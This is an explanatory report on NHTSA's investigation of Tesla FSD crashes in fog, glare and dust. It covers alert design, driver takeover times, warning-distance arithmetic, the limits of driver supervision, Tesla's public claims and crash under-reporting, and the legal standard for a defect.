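FSD's mildest alert appears while the software keeps driving. In a 2024 forum thread, *Auto Pilot also disengaged due to the bad thunderstorm a few miles*, the owner of a 2023 Model S writes that FSD stays on in light rain but may show the message "Poor Weather Detected - FSD Maybe Degraded". This is probably the alert NHTSA calls "FSD Degraded", though the owner may not have quoted it exactly.

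Tesla shows another message, "Camera blocked or blinded", when a camera has little or no view. *Troubleshooting Alerts*, a chapter in the United Arab Emirates edition of Tesla's manual, lists fog, bright sunlight, glare, dirt, condensation and monotonous tunnel walls among the causes. Under the message, Tesla tells the driver to clean the camera or wait for it to recover. Its fuller advice begins, "Continue to your destination. Your vehicle is OK to drive."

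That advice is sensible for someone who is steering the car and has a dirty lens, but much less useful for someone who has FSD on and is heading into a dust cloud. Tesla adds that some or all self-driving features may be unavailable, but neither the message nor the advice includes an instruction to slow down or take over.

FSD gives its strongest alert when the car can't steer itself. Tesla's US manual for the Model S describes this alert as a chime and the message "Take over immediately". A chime also sounds if FSD switches off because a camera is obscured. In a newer European edition, the message is "Self-Driving is Aborting", which describes what the car is doing but leaves the driver to remember from the manual how to respond.

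In a Model S, these last alerts appear on a display behind the steering wheel. The Model 3 and Model Y don't have one, so the driver has to look at the touchscreen in the middle of the dashboard. A driver looking straight ahead, as Tesla requires, could easily miss a silent message there. All four cars whose crashes started the investigation were Model 3s or Model Ys.

Some alerts never reach the driver. NHTSA calls them "non-driver facing", and Tessie's *APP_w331_fsdDegradedUnavailable*, an entry in an independent catalogue of Tesla's alert codes, describes one example. The code means that FSD is limited or unavailable, but it displays no message in the car, and Tessie lists its visibility as "service". It may have nothing to do with the nine crashes, because a sensor error triggers it and a camera pointed into fog may be working perfectly.

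In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks for the size, colour, location, loudness and duration of every alert, and for a picture or sound file of each. It also asks whether the driver can swipe an alert away and, if so, why Tesla allows that. The answers were due on September 23, according to NHTSA's memo granting Tesla more time.

### From red with a chime to silent yellow

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA describes the change in the July letter and asks what led to it, which metrics Tesla used, and whether Tesla tested how it affected drivers' ability to recognise that they need to step in. Tesla did not ask for extra time on this question, so its answer was due on August 12. Tesla does not appear to have explained the change publicly.

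Car makers usually use red for dangers that need immediate action and yellow for caution, so the new colour makes the alert look less urgent. Losing the chime probably matters more, because a driver can hear a chime without looking at the screen.

Tesla's choices are defensible. If the alert came on in every shower, drivers would soon learn to ignore the chime. Yellow is also the right colour if the alert only means that FSD is working less well than usual.

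According to an April 2025 copy of the US manual, the driver hears a chime when FSD switches off. If that is the first audible alert, the earlier alert is silent, and the driver may have no time left to react when the chime sounds. Whether FSD works this way depends on alerts that Tesla has not described publicly, including any that sound as visibility worsens but before FSD switches off.

The change can't explain the fatal crash in Arizona, which happened in November 2023. If the Model Y in that crash had the "FSD Degraded" alert, it should have had the red version with the chime. The other three of the original four crashes probably happened between January and May 2024 and could have come before or after the change, since NHTSA gives only the year. NHTSA also doesn't connect the new alert with the detection system update that Tesla began in June 2024, though one could have been part of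 the other.

### Where the seconds go

NHTSA asks Tesla to measure four intervals for each condition in which FSD recognises the problem and hands control to the driver:

- from the moment the fog, dust or glare comes into view until the system recognises it;
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged or disengage;
- from first detection until the driver gets an alert;
- from the alert until FSD disengages.

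These times can't simply be added up, because the decision time and the alert time are both measured from when the system recognises the condition. FSD could alert the driver before or after it makes its decision. The driver's wait is the time to recognition plus the time from recognition to the alert.

The time to recognition is probably the hardest to measure because it depends on when the obscurity began. That moment is clear when dust blows across a road in a second, but fog often thickens over a mile or more. Someone has to choose the point at which the fog became bad enough to count, and a company that chooses a later point will measure a shorter delay.

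The list also leaves out the conditions that FSD recognises and keeps driving through, so the answer might not include a slow yellow alert that appears while FSD carries on. Tesla's data on the individual crashes should cover some of what is missing.

During the interval between the alert and disengagement, the car keeps steering while the driver works out what is wrong. Without that interval, the driver has to take the wheel and find the hazard at the same time. NHTSA also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers before FSD switches off, and any slowing would give the driver more time.

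Tesla's answer on these intervals was due on August 12 and will probably stay secret, like its earlier ones.

### How quickly people take over

The driver's takeover time is the last delay. It runs from the alert, or from the moment the driver needs to act, to effective braking or steering, so it includes more than a first reaction.

*How Long Does It Take to Stop?*, a 2000 review by Marc Green, estimates how quickly people who are already driving get a foot on the brake after a signal. Drivers who know exactly what is coming take 0.70 to 0.75 seconds. They take about 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but ordinary signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds for a surprise.

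Drivers using automation usually need longer. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of partial or higher automation and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds, so the overall mean is a poor guide to any particular situation.

Urgency explains some of that spread. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control with no emergency ahead. The median was about 4.6 seconds for people who had only been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds for people who had been reading. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds. These figures are too long for an emergency, but they give some idea of how long people take when an alert doesn't convey that there is one,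 as a silent yellow message might not.

Gold and colleagues (2013), in *Take Over!*, warned simulator drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. With five seconds, drivers decided sooner but handled the situation worse. This is a reason to be careful when interpreting short takeover times. A takeover time of two seconds shows that a driver can do something that quickly, but it might be a swerve into the next lane without a look in the mirror.

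Drivers take even longer to regain full control. In another simulator experiment, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed back control. A driver can brake for a stopped car without perfectly steady steering, so this is not the minimum warning time for FSD. The delay matters more when a driver tries to steer around something.

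FSD drivers may react faster or slower than the people in simulator studies. They are supposed to be watching the road already, which should make them faster than people who were reading. The next section examines whether they really are watching. But people in a simulator know they are being tested, and they can usually see the obstacle as soon as they look up. A driver in glare or dust may look up and see nothing wrong. The alert may then be the only sign of danger, and it doesn't show where the danger is.

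In the pooled studies, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner after an alert they could hear or feel than after a purely visual alert or no alert. Naujoks, Mai and Neukum (2014) tested distracted drivers in *The Effect of Urgency of Take-Over Requests* and found that they took several seconds longer to get their hands back on the wheel when the request had no sound. A silent request should delay drivers much less if they are already looking at the right part of the screen.

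None of these experiments compared a red alert that chimes with a silent yellow one in a Tesla, and Tesla changed the colour and sound together. Removing the chime probably slowed some drivers' reactions, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its research on reaction times with FSD, including how it recruited the people it tested. Recruitment matters because a company's own test drivers would probably react faster than its customers.

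### The arithmetic at 65 mph

At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres every second, so an alert that sounds one second before the car would hit a stopped vehicle leaves the driver 29 m. Suppose the driver needs 2.5 seconds to start braking and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The car travels about 73 m before the brakes come on and another 60 m while stopping. To stop within that 133 m, the driver would need the alert about 4.6 seconds before the car would otherwise hit the vehicle.

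The general formula for the warning time is:

T = t + v/(2a)

Here t is the driver's takeover time, v is the car's speed and a is the braking rate. T is the time to impact if nobody brakes, so it is shorter than the car's stopping time of about 6.6 seconds in this example.

| Takeover time | Braking rate | Distance needed | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 7 m/s² (hard, dry road) | 89 m | 3.1 s |
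| 1.5 s | 7 m/s² | 104 m | 3.6 s |
| 2.5 s | 7 m/s² | 133 m | 4.6 s |
| 2.5 s | 4 m/s² (moderate, damp road) | 178 m | 6.1 s |
| 4.6 s | 7 m/s² | 193 m | 6.7 s |
| 4.6 s | 4 m/s² | 239 m | 8.2 s |

US highway designers use the same 2.5 seconds to work out how far ahead a driver must be able to see, and they assume the driver is already driving, so the figure is not pessimistic here. They combine it with gentler braking, 3.4 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of about 196 m at this speed. By that standard, the warning would have to come 6.8 seconds before impact.

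A late alert can still make a crash less severe, but only if it leaves time to brake. The next table again assumes a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard.

| Alert before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 65 mph |
| 2 s | 65 mph |
| 3 s | 57 mph |
| 3.5 s | 47 mph |
| 4 s | 34 mph |
| 4.5 s | 12 mph |
| 4.6 s | The car just stops |

For this driver, less than 2.5 seconds of warning is the same as no alert. After that, each extra half second reduces the impact speed by more than the one before it, because a car loses speed fastest over the last few metres of braking. Going from 3 seconds to 3.5 takes 10 mph off the impact speed, while going from 4 to 4.5 takes off 22. A small delay in the software can therefore determine whether people escape serious injury. With one second of warning, even a driver who braked 0.7 seconds after the alert would crash at about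 60 mph.

These numbers are for a stopped vehicle. If the lead vehicle is moving at a steady 45 mph, the car closes on it at only about 9 m/s, and a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs about 3.1 seconds of warning and a gap of 28 m. The Model Y in Arizona came upon stopped traffic, which is the harder case.

Steering can take less time than braking. Moving a car 2 m sideways takes about 1.4 seconds at a firm 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration, compared with the 2.1 seconds that braking adds to the warning time at 65 mph. But the driver needs clear space to steer into, and may not be able to tell whether the next lane is empty in glare or fog. The Arizona driver told police he had nowhere to go.

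The car could also slow down as it gives the alert. If FSD braked gently, at 2 m/s², during the driver's 2.5 seconds, the distance needed would drop from 133 m to about 107 m. The driver would also feel the car slowing, which is a warning even without a chime. But the car would brake needlessly whenever the alert was false.

### Why the alert has to come before the hazard

In the earlier fog example, where visibility was about 150 m, the detector first detected a car at about 80 m. At 65 mph, a vehicle covers that distance in 2.8 seconds. If FSD waited until then to alert the driver, the driver in the main example would brake for only about a quarter of a second before hitting the car at roughly 60 mph.

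So an alert about a vehicle comes too late in fog like that, even if the software gives it immediately. FSD would need to detect that visibility is too short for its speed, and alert the driver or slow down, before there is anything in the road to hit. The same driver could stop within 80 m only if travelling at about 45 mph or less when the other car came into range.

This is why it makes sense for NHTSA to start timing when the obscurity comes into view. Suppose a dust cloud drifts across the road and hides a stopped truck. The system takes one second to recognise the dust and another half second to sound a chime. The car travels 44 m in those 1.5 seconds, so it has to be about 176 m from the truck when the dust appears, instead of the 133 m needed with no delay. At this speed, each second of delay adds 29 m. The delays in this example are invented because FSD's are not public.

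A better alert can't prevent every crash of this kind. If the dust goes up 100 m in front of a car doing 65 mph and the truck is right behind the dust, no alert will give a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond enough room to stop. But thick fog and low sun usually last for minutes, so a driver who gets an alert at the start has plenty of time to slow down.

### The alert times in the nine crashes

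Neither NHTSA nor Tesla has published how long before impact the driver got an alert in any of the nine crashes. NHTSA says only that alerts did not come "until immediately before the crash occurred" or did not leave "adequate time for the driver to react". It does not say how many seconds it would consider adequate.

NHTSA probably has the time from the last alert to the crash in at least some of the cases, because it would be hard to conclude otherwise that alerts came immediately before impact. It first asked Tesla for these times in 2024, and Tesla's answer to the repeated request was due on September 23. The public may never see that answer. In March 2026, nine days before the upgrade, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its data on eight SGO incidents confidential, partly because the data would reveal how Tesla investigates incidents. The letter does not identify the eight incidents, so it is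 unclear how many are among the nine cases.

Measuring from the last alert can also understate how much warning the driver had. If FSD showed a silent message 12 seconds before a crash and sounded a chime one second before it, the interval from the last alert would be one second, but Tesla could fairly reply that the driver had 12. NHTSA also asks how many alerts of each type the driver got during the drive, but not when each one came, so it would have to find the first one in the car's logs.

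"Immediately before" could cover very different warning times. A one-second alert at highway speed is useless to almost anyone, and Tesla would have a hard time defending it. Three seconds is nearly enough for a very quick driver on a dry road, so Tesla could argue that an attentive driver should have avoided the crash or at least braked hard before it. Drivers also need less warning at lower speeds. At 30 mph, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs only about 3.5 seconds of warning, or 46 m, but the speeds in the nine crashes are not known either.

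## Whether a supervising driver should have prevented the crashes

The main defence of FSD in this investigation is that a driver can see fog or a low sun without the car's help and can brake without waiting for an alert. Much of this defence is correct.

### The case for holding the drivers responsible

In the US edition of the Model S manual, Tesla tells drivers, "You are driving Model S at all times," and says they can override FSD whenever they feel unsure about what it is doing. In the warning about sun and fog quoted earlier, Tesla calls visibility "critical" for FSD. It adds in the Model Y manual, in the chapter *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, that the features may not work as intended when direct sunlight interferes with the cameras. In the European edition, Tesla makes drivers responsible for the car's speed whether or not FSD is on.

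Tesla gave warnings of this kind before the crashes. Edmunds reported that people who joined the early FSD Beta had to accept a notice that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Tesla's *Limitations and Warnings* (2023), from a Model 3 manual saved four months before the Arizona crash, tells drivers using cruise control to keep their eyes on the road and be ready to act. Tesla's 2026 release notes, which Teslascope reproduces, still include the line "Do not become complacent."

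The defence also applies to a driver who never read the manual. Careful drivers slow down when they can't see far enough ahead to stop, and a driver using FSD can still brake. FSD even makes it easier to judge when to slow down, since the driver no longer has to steer and can give the road their full attention. Slowing down early would probably have prevented many crashes of this kind, whatever the cameras could detect. On this view, an alert would have added nothing to what the drivers could already see through the windshield.

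The argument that a supervising driver should have prevented the crash is hard to rebut when the driver had been in thick fog for several minutes. It is weaker when dust blew across the road in a second, or when glare blinded the camera more than the driver.

### Why the driver's view is a poor guide to the camera's

In its 2024 letter, NHTSA wrote that drivers may not know that they are responsible for choosing the conditions in which to use FSD, or may not fully understand what it can do. In July 2026 it raised similar doubts about all nine drivers, including whether they knew they had to step in. Tesla tells every FSD driver to supervise, so few can have been completely unaware of that duty, though a driver who knows it can still fail to realise when FSD needs help. NHTSA bases its doubts on "circumstances reported in the nine crashes" but does not say what those circumstances were.

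A driver can't easily tell how clear the cameras' view is. In low sun, a driver can pull down the visor, put on sunglasses or move their head, but the forward cameras can't adjust in these ways. A smear on the glass in front of the cameras may also be outside the driver's line of sight. The driver may therefore have a usable view of the road when the cameras don't.

In that case the driver can see the stopped vehicle and should brake, but FSD normally brakes for stopped vehicles too, so the driver has a reason to wait. Suppose FSD usually slows at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared. From 65 mph, it would start braking about 140 m away. A driver who waits until then can still stop within 60 m by braking hard, which leaves 80 m, or about 2.8 seconds, to realise that FSD has missed the vehicle and get a foot on the brake. That is only just enough for the driver in the earlier examples,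 who takes 2.5 seconds.

A driver can't reliably tell from the car's screen whether FSD has missed a vehicle. The screen displays the vehicles FSD has detected, but Tesla cautions that it may leave out things the software takes into account. Checking it also means looking away from the road.

Fog or a sun straight ahead can also hide the same vehicle from both the driver and the cameras. Supervision works best when the driver and FSD make different mistakes. To use invented numbers, if each misses one stopped vehicle in 100 in clear air, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same one only once in 10,000. If each misses half in fog, both would miss one in four if their misses were still unrelated, but the figure would probably be closer to one in two, because a pale car far off in fog is hard for both to see.

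The driver still has a duty to slow down, since they can see the fog. But they have to act on the fog alone, before any hazard is visible and while the car keeps driving normally.

### What supervising reliable automation does to attention

Automation that rarely fails turns a driver into a passive supervisor. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who have been supervising automation struggle to understand a failure and choose the right response.

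The best recent test of this with partial automation is a simulator study from Munich, *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). Forty-five people each made five 25-minute drives over about two weeks, using a Level 2 system that handled city traffic well. Near the end of the last drive, the system failed without warning. It did not respond to a 10 km/h speed limit sign and kept going towards a construction barricade in its lane. An attentive driver had almost six seconds from the sign to react.

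The 22 people in the first group had never encountered a limit of the system before. The 23 in the second group had encountered five limits in every drive, such as a difficult left turn or heavy rain, and each time the car had sounded an alert four seconds before handing over control.

| Response to the silent failure | No earlier limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
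| Stepped in only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Of those, came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Hit the barricade | 2 | 1 |

Supervision mostly worked, since 42 of the 45 drivers avoided the barricade. But the drivers had a clear view of it and were travelling at city speeds, and more than a quarter of the 45 still hit it or came very close. The second group also reacted significantly faster. This suggests that timely alerts in fog or rain help with the immediate hazard and also teach drivers that the system has limits. If FSD often drives through glare without an alert, as NHTSA suspects it did before these crashes, its drivers may learn the opposite. However, the participants were mostly young men, and the two groups took part months apart, so the comparison is only suggestive.

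Drivers can also watch the road properly and still act late. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, tested 48 people in a simulator at Leeds, both with and without automation. They told participants that the automation could not respond to hazards. Participants generally looked at hazards just as soon with automation as without it, but they braked or steered 0.6 to 1.0 seconds later. They were also less likely to react to pedestrians who walked up to the road and then stopped. Slowing down for fog is a similar precaution, so automation may discourage that too, though nobody in this experiment drove in fog. In simulated darkness, participants noticed pedestrians coming from the left about half a second later.

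In fog, a one-second delay can determine whether a driver stops in time. In the earlier example with a visibility of about 150 m, if the driver can make out a stopped car at 115 m while travelling at 65 mph on a dry road, braking hard after 1.5 seconds leaves about 11 m to spare. If the driver brakes a second later, they hit the car at about 35 mph. The Leeds delays come from 30 mph streets, so they may not carry over exactly, but they suggest that a person could be attentive enough to avoid a crash when driving but not when supervising.

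Longer studies on real roads find that attention drifts. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, helped run two of them. The first, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), covered three groups using Volvo's system over four weeks. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that one group was distracted more than 30 percent of the time.

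In the second study, 14 people new to partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla with Autopilot for a month. Fast Company Middle East reports that they covered over 12,000 miles with the system and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel. Over the month they responded faster, but they also learned how long they could ignore the road without consequences, and spent more time looking away and doing other things.

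That study is small and concerns an older system, so we can't infer from it how often FSD drivers look away today. None of this research shows what the nine drivers were doing. But the research makes it unreasonable to assume that someone who has supervised good automation for months will be as ready to act as someone who is driving.

### What the cabin camera can and cannot detect

Tesla uses a cabin camera to check the driver's eyes and hands for signs of inattention. The camera can't detect whether the driver has noticed the fog, has seen a car in it, or is waiting for FSD to brake. A driver who is looking straight ahead but can see almost nothing because of sun glare could pass this check.

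The Munich simulator also had monitoring of this kind, but three drivers still hit the barricade. The monitoring warned drivers who looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in any 30, in line with United Nations and European test rules.

Low sun also complicates driver monitoring, because people often wear sunglasses in it. FSD version 12.4.1, from mid-2024, was the first to rely on the cabin camera instead of regular nudges to the steering wheel, and Not Tesla App's *Tesla FSD V12.4.1 Goes Out* reported that the camera could not see through sunglasses. Tesla now says that monitoring stays active when the driver wears sunglasses and doesn't need a full view of the eyes, but it doesn't explain how. If the software falls back on head position, it could miss a driver who glances down at a phone. The original four crashes probably happened before version 12.4.1, under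 the older monitoring system.

Other parts of the design may make drivers slower to step in. FSD switches off when the driver steers or presses the brake. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers used to systems that do this are less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in a tricky situation. They might be similarly reluctant to brake in fog if they only want to slow down a little, because braking switches FSD off. Current versions also have slower speed profiles, which let a driver who thinks of them slow down without switching FSD off.

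Tesla could also teach drivers more before they start. In Europe, they have to watch a video and pass a short quiz before FSD will work. The US manual mentions only a pop-up window to read and accept. NHTSA has asked Tesla how well customers understand what FSD can do in poor visibility. It also asked which activities Tesla considers acceptable while FSD is on, and what keeps drivers involved when the monitoring is not warning them.

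### What NHTSA decided about Autopilot

NHTSA addressed the driver-responsibility argument earlier, in its 2021–2024 investigation of Autopilot (numbered EA22002 in its second stage). NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that the agency reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, mostly because the data were poor, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not on. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.

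NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the timing for 109 of those crashes:

| How long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

NHTSA also had data on the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82 percent of them, the driver did not brake at all or braked less than a second before the crash.

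NHTSA faulted Autopilot's design, even though these figures look like strong support for blaming drivers. The drivers had met Tesla's own requirements for staying engaged, and crashed anyway. The agency found that Autopilot's controls were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving, and that this led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings. Tesla's defence in the present case would have to overcome this precedent, in which NHTSA treated the design as defective even though a driver could have prevented a crash.

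The pattern in those crashes probably doesn't hold in reduced visibility. At 65 mph, a driver has five seconds to see a hazard only if it is visible from 145 m away. In the fog example above, the driver could see the stopped car for only about four seconds, and in fog three times as dense, that would fall to about 1.3 seconds. By the measure NHTSA used for Autopilot, even a completely distracted driver in that fog would seem to have had little chance.

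A fairer measure would also count how long the driver could see the fog, glare or dust itself. A driver who spends two minutes in fog without slowing down has had plenty of notice, even if the car ahead appears only at the last moment, while one who meets a dust cloud two seconds before the crash has had almost none. NHTSA should be able to measure both intervals from video of the crashes, but it has published neither for any of the nine.

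NHTSA put 75 crashes involving FSD Beta in a separate category, so the 211 frontal crashes involved Autopilot, which is another reason to be careful with the comparison.

### The 15 public statements

The defence also depends on drivers hearing Tesla's warnings rather than its other messages about FSD. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA lists 15 examples of Tesla's public messages about the system: ten posts by the company on X, four by Musk, and one from Tesla's website. It asks Tesla whether each is accurate, whether it implies more automation than FSD has, and whether Tesla plans to revise it.

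Four of the statements concern weather or driving conditions. The table sets two of them beside the manual, along with one about attention.

| Public statement | Tesla's manual |
|---|---|
| Tesla: "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" | Low visibility "can significantly degrade performance" |
| Musk: "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" | Direct sun, fog, rain and snow can all degrade performance |
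| Musk, asked about texting while using FSD: "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" | "Do not use handheld devices" |

Musk made his claim about all conditions in reply to someone who had written that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla could argue that this claim and the whiteout claim are both literally true, because a system can operate in bad weather and still perform worse. But a driver could take them to mean that FSD copes well in such weather, and neither includes a caution about visibility.

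These particular statements are unlikely to have contributed to the crashes, given their timing. The number in an X post's address encodes its posting time, which dates all 14 posts to October 2024 or later, after the original four crashes. Musk's reply about all conditions dates from June 2025 and the whiteout post from January 2026. All seven crashes with SGO reports probably happened before either post, judging by the report numbers. Another post, in which Tesla wrote that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions", appeared around March 29, 2026, eleven days after NHTSA upgraded the case.

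In a May 2024 email, which NHTSA attached to its first letter in the case, the agency told Tesla that posts the company had shared on X conflicted with its instructions to drivers. One post, with 50.3 million views, promoted FSD as a way to reduce fatigue and shared a video of a driver with hands off the wheel. Tesla's website at the time also carried a video that opened with the statement that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". NHTSA asked Tesla to make its publicity consistent with its manual, and said that social media reaches the public better than owner's manuals do.

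No public evidence shows that any of the nine drivers saw or believed such messages. The messages are better evidence about FSD drivers in general, and about how much Tesla can expect from a paragraph in the manual.

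## What nine crashes can prove and where the investigation stands

Nine crashes are enough to show that a problem recurs, but not how common it is. Calculating a crash rate requires the number of crashes and the miles driven in the same conditions. Tesla has not published how many miles FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust, and NHTSA suspects that the crash count is incomplete.

### Why nine crashes give no crash rate

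FSD's total mileage is the wrong denominator for judging how it copes with fog, because most of those miles were presumably in clear air, where this particular failure can't happen. This weakens the obvious defence of FSD, that nine crashes are very few for a system that has covered billions of miles. If the total were 8 billion, for example, there would be one reduced-visibility crash every 890 million miles, which sounds excellent but doesn't show how often FSD crashes when visibility is poor.

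The next table divides the same invented total by different shares of driving in poor visibility. The last column shows the results if the true number of crashes is twice as high.

| Share of miles in poor visibility | Miles in poor visibility | Miles per crash (9 crashes) | Miles per crash (18 crashes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 8.9 million | 4.4 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 890,000 | 440,000 |
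| 0.01% | 800,000 | 89,000 | 44,000 |

The result varies a hundredfold depending on a share that nobody outside Tesla knows. Chance adds more uncertainty, because with only nine crashes, the long-run average for the same amount of driving could plausibly be from about 4 to 17 crashes.

A regulator should still consider total miles when deciding what to investigate first, although they don't show whether FSD is safe to use in fog. If drivers rarely meet thick fog, even a high crash rate in fog will hurt few people overall.

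Even a reliable crash rate would need a comparison, ideally the rate for people driving similar cars manually in the same conditions. The nine crashes also exclude the times when FSD failed to detect a vehicle but the driver braked in time, and a count of those would be more informative about the software than the crashes are.

In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the miles its cars have driven each month by model and driving mode, including FSD and manual driving, but not by weather. The requested figures start on July 1, 2024, after the original four crashes and probably after a fifth, so they cover the period of at most five of the nine crashes, and probably no more than four.

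Tesla might struggle to break down FSD miles by weather. The easy method would be to count the miles on which FSD's software detected poor visibility, but NHTSA suspects that software of failing to detect it. Matching each car's position to weather records would be more independent of the software. This should work reasonably well for widespread fog but badly for a cloud of dust behind a truck. Glare may be the easiest condition to identify, because engineers can calculate the sun's position, compare it with the direction of the road, and check for cloud.

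Tesla's published safety figures do not fill the gap. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA released by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal object to claims by Tesla's leaders that FSD is "10x safer" than a human driver or has "85% less crashes". Citing a Reuters investigation, they write that Tesla compared air bag crashes in its own cars with a broader federal category that covers crashes after which a vehicle was towed. It also compared its fairly new cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older. Both choices make FSD look better. Even a sound overall figure wouldn't settle the question, because a system can be safer than human drivers on average but worse than them in fog.

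### Why the count may be too low

The count of nine crashes may be too low. According to NHTSA, Tesla described "internal data and labeling limitations" that prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD on. NHTSA believes these limitations could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it examined, but it does not say which parts or how many crashes might be missing.

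Uneven records would also make it harder to tell whether FSD has improved. If Tesla found crashes more reliably in 2025 than in 2023, the count could rise even as the software got better. A fall in the count after an update might likewise reflect only poorer labelling.

A severe crash can also stop the car from reporting it. Tesla learns of many crashes from data sent over the car's mobile connection. Senator Markey's office notes that no data is sent if the crash disables that equipment, which has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile coverage or damage to the car may affect what it captures. The company can still hear about such a crash from the police, a lawsuit or the news, but probably later. If this accounts for a large share of the crashes missing from the count, the missing crashes are likely to be worse than average.

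According to the senators, Tesla counts a crash as an FSD crash in its public statistics only if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before. NHTSA's reporting order uses a window of 30 seconds, and the July letter uses 15. A crash in which the driver took over six seconds before impact would therefore be missing from Tesla's statistics but not from NHTSA's investigation.

### The audit of late reports

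NHTSA opened a separate audit, AQ25002, on August 19, 2025, to find out why Tesla had filed many crash reports late. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes, many of them in a single batch. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

Of the seven numbered reports in the visibility case, only 13781-7181 is on that list. It probably describes the January 2024 crash in California, but that crash would not have been several months old in early February 2024, the earlier estimate of when Tesla filed the report. Either Tesla filed it later than the steady numbering suggests, which seems more likely, or the report describes a different crash.

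The Arizona report, 13781-8004, is not on the list, although Tesla filed it seven months after Johna Story's death. NHTSA may have accepted that Tesla didn't know about the crash until June 2024, or it may have handled that report separately. The report's absence is weak evidence that Tesla did not break the reporting deadline.

In October 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla when it first learned of each crash on the list. It also asked about system outages since August 2021 and about faulty communication equipment in the cars. Another question was whether Tesla had finished searching "older data", which the company had begun to do after realising that some of its sources were not identifying crashes as intended. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that, according to a newspaper headline, killed four people and that Tesla blamed on a drunk driver.

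Tesla replied on November 21, 2025 and asked NHTSA to keep the marked material secret permanently, so the public can't tell whether the search of older data found more crashes in fog or glare. Crashes reported late eventually enter the record, but a crash that Tesla never identified as involving FSD would not. Nine is therefore best read as a minimum, although one or two of the nine may not belong, such as the Virginia crash under a cloudy sky.

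### What the law counts as a defect

For NHTSA to seek a recall, US law requires a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The agency does not have to calculate a crash rate first.

The leading case on defects, *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), concerned wheels that GM had fitted to about 200,000 pickups in the 1960s. Some of the wheels had failed, and GM blamed owners for loading the trucks beyond the manual's weight limits with campers and other heavy bodies. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a component is defective if it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation", which includes misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

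This weakens a defence that relies on Tesla's manual. GM's manual also set limits, and the company had written to owners about the danger, but the court refused to count only failures in trucks used as instructed. A driver trusting FSD too much in fog is at least as foreseeable as an owner putting a heavy camper on a pickup. However, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the failures came from abuse it could not have foreseen, and the court overturned the judgment against GM so that the company could try to prove this.

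In a guidance bulletin on automated safety technology, NHTSA (2016) interprets case law to mean that a "significant" number of failures only has to be more than trivial, and need not be a substantial percentage of the total. Whether a number is significant depends on the failure rate, the rate for comparable components, how important the component is to safety, and how much harm its failure does.

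The wheel case had far more failures than this one. The government submitted owners' statements reporting 436 failed wheels and projected that it could have documented 1,503 out of 810,000, or about one wheel in 540. Nine crashes among 3.2 million Teslas is about one crash for every 356,000 cars.

That comparison unfairly favors Tesla because it compares part failures with crashes. A broken wheel counted as a failure whether or not the truck crashed. The equivalent for FSD would be every time the degradation detection system missed fog or glare, or warned too late, including times when nothing was in the road. There could be thousands of these failures, and Tesla's records are the only likely place to find them.

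NHTSA would still have to connect the failures to the defect. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), a case about X-Cars skidding under braking, a federal trial court wrote that a more than trivial number of "defect-induced failures" creates a presumption that the whole class of vehicles is defective, which the manufacturer must rebut. GM won that case and won again on appeal in *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988). NHTSA cites the appeal ruling for the principle that a defect finding may depend on how a vehicle's failure rate compares with its peers'. Tesla could use that principle to ask how other companies' partial automation performs in fog, but nobody has published the data needed to answer.

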